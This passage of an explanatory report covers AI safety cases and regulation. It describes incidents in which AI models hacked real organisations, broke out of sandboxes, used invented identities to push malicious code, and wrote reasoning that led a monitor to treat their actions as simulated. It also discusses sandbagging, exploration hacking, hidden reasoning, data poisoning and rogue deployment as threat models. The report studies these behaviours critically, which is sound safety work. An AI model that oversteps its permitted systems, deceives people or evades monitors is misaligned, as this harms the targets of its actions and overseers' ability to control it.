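| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
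| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

In most of the 23 per cent, the model only read pages or data. Proof that a target is real won't stop a model that already believes this and thinks it has permission, so a test designer who relied on warning signs would have to know which policy would read them. Warnings can support a claim about a particular model in a particular setting, but they cannot support a claim about the environment that covers every policy, as cutting the network cable can.

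The timing of a reminder also mattered. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if three of its own turns came in between. An instruction at the start might work better, because the model would not yet have begun the attack, but it would also have to remain effective over many hours.

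The replays also weakened a hopeful conclusion from July by showing that one good outcome in one transcript was very little evidence about the model's policy. Anthropic had pointed out that the internal research model, the most recent of the three it then discussed, stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When researchers restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop.

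### One exercise, different models

Anthropic also ran several models through simulations that recreated parts of the incidents. In one, a model could capture the flag only by going outside the permitted systems. A second set used ordinary coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which it runs. The table gives the share of runs in which a model took a severely harmful action in the first simulation and the share in which it tried to escape in the second set.

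| Model | Harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The environment cannot easily account for the large difference between 82 per cent and the roughly 30 per cent for the two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the order of the models changes from one column to the other. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.7 in the hacking exercise and far better in the coding tasks. Opus 4.7 had one of the lower rates in the hacking exercise, although it had attacked a real company four times. Even a claim that one model is safer than another therefore needs to state which class of environments it covers.

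Anthropic gives several reasons to distrust the exact rates. Another AI ran the exercises and adapted them to draw out bad behaviour, so the setting was not strictly the same for every model and the rates are probably too high. Nobody knows how often models face an impossible task with unclear permissions in real work. Every run with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise involved a model that treated at least part of the situation as fake. The newer models concluded that they were in a simulation less often, and acted on that conclusion less often when they did. But the conclusion was correct in these exercises, so the exercises cannot show what the newer models would do if they reached it wrongly, as happened on the real internet.

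### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for a root cause of the biased reasoning and did not find one. Milder forms, such as a model arguing that a shortcut kept to the letter of the rules, appeared in about 2 to 4 per cent of the training episodes it examined. They did not become more common as training went on, so training did not obviously reward them.

Training may still have made a difference, even though the incidents had no single root cause. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included early versions of tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. For example, some tasks were impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It also penalised the second version for asking unnecessary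 questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released it because employees found it much more usable.

A later experiment started from a copy of the model taken midway through training. On a 1-to-10 scale of bias severity, that copy averaged about 5.2. Further training with a wider set of boundary tasks lowered the average to about 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

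Anthropic's August report describes another experiment, in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that were open to reward hacking. In a simulated version of a separate incident involving OpenAI's models, the trained model attacked an outside platform in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight production models did so. This shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused Mythos 5's behaviour.

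These results support modest claims about the learning algorithm, such as that boundary tasks tend to reduce biased reasoning. They came too late to help with the release. At the time, Anthropic had only one run of each version, too few to distinguish a small effect of the procedure from chance.

### Which part failed?

The incidents had many of what lawyers call *but-for causes*, conditions without which the harm would not have happened. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The filters on its public products would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. A working command for giving up might have prevented the January incident, since the model tried to abandon the task eight times. Some of the break-ins depended on weak passwords at the organisations attacked, though few people would blame those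 organisations for a test they knew nothing about.

Whether a more careful model would have prevented the harm depends on how careful it was and how often it ran. If Mythos 5.1's 33 per cent rate of severely harmful actions applied to real exercises and runs were independent, four runs would have an 80 per cent chance of producing at least one such action. At 5 per cent per run, the chance would be 19 per cent. Isolation would have been more dependable here, because the Claude models used a connection that was already open. Isolation can also fail. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

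So but-for causation cannot settle whether the environment or the model failed. A better test is which requirements each one breached. The environment should have had no internet connection, but it had one. Anthropic also holds that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail, and Mythos 5 did not. Both therefore failed, and fixing one would not fix the other.

The prompt contributed to the harm but did not breach any stated requirement. In August, Anthropic introduced a requirement for prompts, asking outside testers to specify what is in scope and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the description becomes false and misleads the model, but the instruction still applies.

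Responsibility is a separate question, because people helped cause both breaches. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither detected the open connection before the tests. Anthropic also chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. In July it committed to approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a good way to get repairs made, but it does not settle how to divide the blame between the two companies.

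A fault in the model can also disable a safeguard around it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The same biased reasoning therefore contributed to both the model's failure and the monitor's.

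### A test with the internet left on

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) connected its test models to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* says the aim was to measure what models can do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

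Mythos 5 caused incidents in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models caused none, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each, and nine runs without an incident are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent. The runs were also not independent, because one agent changed the environment for later agents by leaving public messages and reusable accounts that they found and used.

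The open connection was again necessary for what happened, but this time it was part of the design. AISI faults its earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable, which it did not revisit quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone. OpenAI explains that AISI counted GPT-5.6 Sol's actions as unsanctioned because the task did not require them and they involved real services outside the exercise. In some runs, faulty prompts led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. However, agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation.

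Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report from AISI. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both reports found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from the models' awareness that they were in a test. In November, Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported reduced sandbox-breaking, and the same doubt applies to this and other later progress.

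An outside investigation might help to resolve it. In September, Anthropic announced that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had agreed to investigate the four Claude incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. METR's findings do not appear to be public as of early December 2026. METR's October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate and based solely on that risk report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The experts could repeat Anthropic's comparisons between settings and between policies with the models alone, but they would need the training data to check Anthropic's search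 for a root cause.

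## Safety cases that combine claims about training, model and deployment

Anthropic and AISI examined their models' break-ins afterwards, but a developer about to deploy a model has to argue in advance that serious harm is unlikely. This argument usually combines evidence about how the developer trained the model, how the model behaves in tests and what safeguards surround it. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Six industries in the UK already use them, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to AI that might cause a catastrophe.

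### Objective, scope, argument and evidence

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft the letters that patients take home. The *objective* of its safety case might be that fewer than one letter in 10,000 goes out with a dangerous dosing error. The *scope* would be one version of the model, used for adult patients in that hospital for a year, with a doctor reading every letter. The *argument* could be that the model makes such an error in one letter in 1,000 and doctors miss one error in 20, so one letter in 20,000 goes out with an error. The *evidence* would be tests of the model on old cases and a trial in which someone plants errors in letters and counts how many the doctors catch.

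The model's error rate depends on the policy, while the rate at which doctors miss those errors depends on its environment. The hospital needs both figures to meet its objective. It also has to assume that doctors catch the model's errors as often as they catch planted ones. If the model's errors look more plausible than the planted ones and doctors miss one in five, one letter in 5,000 goes out with an error, which is twice the limit.

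Clymer and colleagues set out six steps for a larger case. The developer describes everything it wants to deploy, including the AI systems, other software and people. It lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model's weights. It then divides the system into parts, argues that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and finally considers how the parts might cause one together. The last step matters when, for example, one AI agent writes code and another reviews it, because if both run the same model, the reviewer may overlook the same mistakes that the writer makes.

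The aim of such a case is to show that the chance of catastrophe over a fixed period is acceptably low. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance, and would require a new assessment before the developer extends the period. They also want regulators to read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case.

### Four kinds of argument

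Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds and expect developers to move from one to the next as AI becomes more capable.

An *inability* argument is the claim that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. This is a claim about the policy across a very wide class of environments. To support it, a team of testers works out how the AI or its users might cause a catastrophe, designs simpler tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do, and shows that the AI fails at them even after fine-tuning. Testing fine-tuned versions extends the argument to other policies that someone could make from the same weights. However, the testers may not think of the best plan, or of the best software to build around the model.

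A *control* argument is the claim that restrictions in an AI's deployment environment would prevent a catastrophe even if the AI did its best to cause one.

In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer accepts that the AI could cause a catastrophe but claims that it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. This is again a policy claim, but about propensity instead of capability. The developer has to show that the good behaviour will persist under distribution shift and on "black swans", which are rare inputs that tests miss but that occur in use. Clymer and colleagues think that showing this for advanced AI will probably take fundamental research advances.

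A *deference* argument relies on AI advisers that judge the system to be safe. It concerns two policies, the system's and the adviser's. The developer first needs a trustworthiness argument for the adviser, because a developer unsure whether its model is honest gains little by asking a second model whose honesty is equally uncertain.

None of the four is directly about the learning algorithm. Facts about training come in as evidence, mostly for trustworthiness.

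### Training by debate for a forgiving deployment

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most detailed attempt to build a safety case on training. It concerns a hypothetical AI that does research inside an AI company slightly better than people do. Such an AI might sabotage the company's work, for example by reporting false results, and people could not reliably detect this by reading its reports.

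The company therefore trains it by *debate*. Two AIs argue over the answer to a question, a person judges, and training rewards the winner. In the version Buhl and colleagues consider, a "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims and an "estimator" gives each one a probability. A person who could not check two weeks of research may be able to check a single step. The rules should make honesty the best strategy for both AIs, so that they become honest as they approach their best possible play.

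The safety case needs four claims, and they concern different things.

| Claim | What it is about | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Both AIs have come close to their best possible play | The trained policy | A model avoids trying some strategies that would win |
| AIs that play this well rarely give wrong answers | The training procedure | Flaws that neither AI can find, or judges who reward wrong answers |
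| Further training during use keeps errors rare | The training procedure and the environment together | The work changes faster than the training can follow |
| The remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | The deployment environment | A single wrong answer can do great damage |

Training can fail to reach best play because of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed check is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee against exploration hacking.

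Even when both AIs play optimally, debate can fail to reward honesty if an argument has flaws that neither can find. In older forms of debate, a debater lost if it could not point to the flaw in its opponent's argument, so a dishonest debater could avoid defeat by making an argument too complex for anyone to find the flaw. The prover-estimator version is designed to make this strategy lose. It works only on questions whose answers don't change much when the estimator's probabilities change slightly. On other questions it returns no answer, which makes it less useful but no less safe.

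The claim about further training uses Christiano's low-stakes condition and a bound on the harm. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before the company retrains the model, and T the total number of decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the total shortfall compared with an aligned AI grows no faster than

ρ · k · √T.

If ρ is £2 and k is 200, then ignoring a constant factor, the shortfall is at most £400,000 after a million decisions, or 40 pence a decision. After 100 million decisions it is at most £4 million, or 4 pence a decision. The bound is not useful if a single decision can cost £1 billion.

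The deployment is designed to keep ρ small. One copy of the AI talks to the company's researchers but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. It works on a question for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

The resets and the missing connection limit what the AI can do directly, but they have much less effect on what the company does with the papers. A 1 per cent bound on errors allows any ten of 1,000 answers to be wrong, including the answer on whether the company's next model is safe to release. Whether errors are tolerable therefore depends on how people use the papers as well as on the controls in the data centre. A company could protect itself by having people repeat the few experiments behind a major decision, though this would use up some of the time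 the AI saves.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, but their sketch is useful because it identifies what is missing. It also shows that even a safety case built mainly on theory about training needs claims about the particular trained policy and about where that policy will run.

### A model too weak to scheme

Google DeepMind made an inability argument about a model that it had already released. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at the company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The argument avoids the harder task of showing that the model is aligned, and it has two premises:

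1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, judging by its results on tasks designed to measure them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers examined the safety case for about a day a week over three months. Much of their difficulty was in telling whether the "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included the software around it, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Tests of the bare model might understate what the product can do, because a model without memory cannot carry a plan from one session to the next. They might also overstate it, because guardrails might stop something that the bare model would manage.

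The safety case specified neither the model nor the setting clearly. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. A faulty change could do far more harm in software that runs on billions of phones than in a research notebook. The case also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

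They then looked for counterexamples to the first premise. DeepMind supported it by arguing that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to a sensitive system and a failure of the usual checks, not stealth.

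Knight Capital is the weaker example because its $460 million loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which CrowdStrike's accident exceeds. DeepMind could reply that both were honest mistakes, while its argument concerns an AI that acts on purpose, but a deliberate change that looks like a mistake can get past the same checks. Disguising sabotage as a mistake takes some skill, though probably less than the best human deceivers have. The counterexample refutes the supporting premise about human oversight and makes the stealth requirement doubtful, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have carried out such sabotage.

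On the second premise, the reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do the tasks DeepMind had set. They judged the same results to be only weak evidence that it lacked those abilities in real use, partly because nothing ruled out sandbagging.

Even a sound inability argument would not hold for long. It relies on the model lacking situational awareness, which DeepMind is likely to keep improving because it makes models more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what behaviour would make it invalid. They also objected that the case assessed only the product. In aviation and nuclear power, a company must also give evidence about its working methods and management, because testing alone is never enough when a failure could be so serious.

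The reviewers did not know whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the release or had published it only as research, and they held it to the stricter standard of a release decision. They also praised the case for being unusually clear about its structure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that researchers design alignment safety cases to justify a system after its development. In established industries, engineers start the safety case early and use it throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Starting early lets a team respond to a hazard by changing its plans, instead of having to retrain a finished model, restrict it or explain the hazard away.

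### How Anthropic divides up its risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 makes a broader argument about models already in use. One section estimates the risk that a misaligned model will exploit its access inside a powerful organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, and so make later catastrophes more likely. The essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the eight pathways Anthropic considers, which include holding back effort on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, escaping to outside computers and undermining government decisions. The estimate focuses on Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

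Anthropic distinguishes known misalignment from two unknown kinds. *Pervasive* misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs. *Context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss, like the fault in the model that misbehaved when a prompt mentioned the sea. For each kind, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the risk is the product of three factors:

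chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The product is true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in the estimates. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the estimates and the numbered claims that support them.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and expected harm | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
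| Known | High chance, low harm (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low chance (Claim 3), harm not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 3 combines evidence about training with evidence about the finished models. Three of its four supporting arguments concern training. The first is that Anthropic's earlier models, which were trained in similar ways, showed no severe and pervasive misalignment. The second is that when researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misalignment was easy to notice. The third is that the training that produced Mythos 5 and Model 2 is somewhat unlikely to have caused such misalignment without anyone noticing. The fourth argument is that alignment tests of the finished models would probably have revealed it.

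The argument from similar training has a weakness, because models trained by similar general methods can still differ in their individual training tasks. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 by a general method similar to that of its predecessors but left out the boundary tasks, and that omission probably mattered.

Mowshowitz is more worried about the alignment tests. Anthropic knows what it will measure, so it may unintentionally train models to do well on those measures. The *Risk Report* includes a review of the argument by Claude, which raised the same concern. That review is a small example of deference. A reader who doubts whether Claude is aligned can give weight to its objection, which anyone can check, but not to any reassurance.

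Claim 5 concerns the deployment. For most kinds of harm that people could reverse, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would have to make many attempts, that some would happen where monitors could see them, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then act. Suppose monitors have a 30 per cent chance of catching each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in ten is 97 per cent. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance that the monitors cannot detect this kind of behaviour at all, the chance of catching at least one attempt cannot exceed 90 per cent, however many the model makes.

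Such blind spots are realistic, since Mythos 5's written reasoning had misled a monitor during the exercises that Anthropic examined. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had run about 141,000 evaluations in which a model might have reached the internet, and learned of this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. A safeguard may also be absent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, from another section of the same *Risk Report*, that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months from May 2025. A safety case that assumed those filters ran everywhere would have been wrong for those 11 months, even though the filters themselves worked.

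### When every factor rests on one premise

Claim 1 of the *Risk Report* is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine the methods that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. This claim supports nearly all the factors in the three-factor product, though it is not one of them. The good record of earlier models, good results in alignment tests, and monitoring that finds no problems are reassuring only if the models involved could not hide their faults.

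An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1 chance that its model is dangerously misaligned, a 0.1 chance that such a model would try something catastrophic, and a 0.1 chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. If each figure takes the earlier ones into account, the risk is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose that all three estimates assume the model cannot deceive its testers and monitors, that this assumption has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and that the risk would then be 0.2. The total becomes

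0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.011.

This is 11 times the original figure, and over 90 per cent of it comes from the unlikely case that the assumption is false. Making the safeguards ten times better at stopping a model that cannot deceive them would lower the total only from about 0.011 to 0.010. Halving the doubt about the assumption, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, would lower it to about 0.006. So a developer with limited time should work on reducing doubt about the assumption the estimates share before improving any one of them.

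The same reasoning applies to Claim 3. Each of its four arguments alone makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one only to the extent that they could fail independently.

Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. According to Mowshowitz, it also grants that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now. The evidence is that models do badly on tests of whether they can reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, and disguise their actions. But a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and fail them on purpose.

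Claim 1 is an inability claim, much like DeepMind's, and it too may stop being true as models improve. Training can also weaken it. Mowshowitz points to Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. Penalising bad thoughts may teach a model to stop having them or only to stop writing them down, and a monitor that reads the reasoning cannot distinguish the two.

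Anthropic's overall rating for misalignment risk rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz points out that the rating could not have been lower than "low" anyway, because the overall risk includes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which is rated "low" in Claim 8.

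### Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting its argument

In METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but their reasoning differed from Anthropic's. They relied mainly on the limits of what the models could do and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

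The reason a model's risk is low affects what a reader can infer about the next model. A more capable model trained in the same way may also be safe if the risk is low because training produces well-behaved models, but if current models are just not capable enough to cause serious harm, each improvement in capability removes some of the protection.

The review also has limits. It relied on a single document, and METR describes it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions, and METR reports that it changed none of its own conclusions during Anthropic's check.

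METR had already judged a conclusion separately from the argument for it in an earlier case. According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report*, there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the document did not adequately support this rating. METR reviewed the subject again in November, with much more access to private data, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). This time it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

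A threshold of this kind gives people time to prepare before the danger arrives. A developer can therefore be right that its current models are safe but late in preparing for the next ones. A safety case with a fixed date does not reveal this delay unless it also covers what the developer will do next.

### From models to companies

These assessments have widened in scope. Anthropic's pilot report of summer 2025 covered two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its verdict of "very low but not negligible" risk also applied to future models within a stated scope. That comes close to a claim about the algorithm, since it covers policies that did not yet exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally.

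It makes sense for a safety case about harm inside a company to cover more than a single model. A model that writes code there may work alongside other models, be monitored by another, and have permissions that an employee granted months ago. A separate safety case for each model could easily leave out how they interact.

METR took the same approach to several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It considers the danger of a *rogue deployment*, in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR organised the assessment around whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

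Means, motive and opportunity correspond to different kinds of evidence. Means are capabilities, which evaluators can measure in tests. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure, and a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Some of the tasks that agents could complete would take a person weeks. Motive is propensity. To study it, METR collected incidents of misbehaviour and plotted them by how deceptive the agent was and how far it had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended. Opportunity is a property of the environment, and depends on what each company lets its agents do and how closely it watches them.

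A safety case has to combine claims about training, model and deployment for the same company. Suppose one company has very capable agents and strict monitoring, while another has weaker agents and almost no monitoring. Tests of the models alone would rank the first company's agents as more dangerous, even though a rogue deployment might be more likely at the second.

METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment. This conclusion does not specify how likely such a deployment was, and an agent that can start one may be unable to keep it going once people look for it. The finding is still hard to reconcile with a safety case that relies on means, motive or opportunity being absent.

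METR's assessment covered only 16 February to 16 March 2026. A company can change its models, permissions and monitoring in less than a month, so the conclusion cannot be assumed to apply to the agents used in December. The assessment also excluded indirect ways of undermining human control. For example, it would not count an agent that writes a slightly too favourable report on its successor's safety, because that agent starts no rogue deployment, but the debate sketch aims to prevent this kind of sabotage.

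## What regulators approve: models, systems, uses or companies

Rapid changes inside AI companies are as much a problem for regulators as for METR. A regulator can approve a model, a system, a use or a company, and that choice determines which later changes void the approval. For example, retraining a model may void an approval of the model but not an approval of the company that made it.

Current and proposed laws apply to the use of an AI, the trained model, the training procedure or the company. Many require tests and documents rather than approval, but developers still need to know which changes mean they must repeat this work.

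### Uses and the systems built for them

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its *intended purpose*, the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The listed purposes include screening job applicants, grading students and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The high-risk category also includes AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The same language model can therefore be part of a high-risk hiring tool and of a recipe app that is not high-risk.

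The provider of a high-risk system must assess it before putting it on the market. The assessment concerns the whole system, since it covers the training data, accuracy, record-keeping and arrangements for human oversight. Singhal notes that the organisation using the system must also follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

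A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Whoever makes the change takes on the provider's duties. If a school buys a spelling correction tool and starts using it to grade entrance exams, the school becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the weights have not changed.

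This is close to a policy claim with a stated class of environments, and it resembles California's power to bar Waymo's cars from freeways while allowing them on city streets. It works only if lawmakers can list the dangerous uses in advance. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan doubt that they can. They discuss a Texas bill that would have required an impact assessment for any AI that materially affected access to work or services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

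They also argue that rules on use come too late for some dangers. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive people, its users can seldom detect this and may be deceived themselves. This is a good reason to add duties for the developer, but not to drop rules on use, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot check how every hospital or school will use it.

### Medical devices that change after approval

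A rule that voids an approval after every modification discourages improvement. A hospital might keep an outdated model because its supplier does not want to repeat the approval process. In 2022, the US Congress authorised a partial solution for medical devices. A manufacturer applying to sell a device can also submit a *predetermined change control plan*. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application.

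The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, published in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the performance measures and the results that each new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan might let a manufacturer use X-rays from new scanners to retrain software that detects lung disease, but not turn it into software that recommends treatment.

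In this report's terms, the FDA approves a training procedure together with a test that each resulting policy must pass. This is much safer than approving the procedure alone. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 retrained versions are worse than they should be, and that the test passes 5 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the rest. The manufacturer can then release 5 bad versions and 810 good ones, so about 0.6 per cent of releases are bad, compared with 10 per cent without the test.

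The calculation assumes that the test stays equally good at catching bad versions. If a manufacturer keeps adjusting its software until it passes on the same test images, the final version may do well only on those images. The calculation also needs a narrow measure of success. Experts can establish which patients had the disease when testing an X-ray classifier, but nobody could write a protocol that covers every task for a general-purpose assistant.

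The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in the original assessment.

### Models and the people who modify them

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that apply whatever people use them for. Providers must document these models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risks to society from the most advanced capabilities. Their providers must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules did not delay them.

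Here the duty attaches to the model, so the law has to define when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were likely to reach this level.

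The rule spares thousands of small businesses from evaluating a model they have only adapted. But it is a very poor test of whether a model's behaviour has changed, because fine-tuning can undo safeguards or cause broad misbehaviour with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model.

A stricter rule would require too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that companies constantly make small changes to a model's weights and the software around it, and that requiring a full set of disclosures for each change would be unworkable. A better rule might require a short set of tests after any fine-tuning, and a full evaluation only if the results change. It would still miss changes that the short tests don't measure.

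### Computing power as a trigger

The computing power used to train a model is part of the training procedure, and legislators like to base thresholds on it because they can apply them before the trained policy exists. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the usual reasons for this approach. For a given type of model, more computing power generally means greater capabilities, and it is fairly easy to measure. A high threshold also exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators can anticipate large training runs because these runs need scarce chips and energy.

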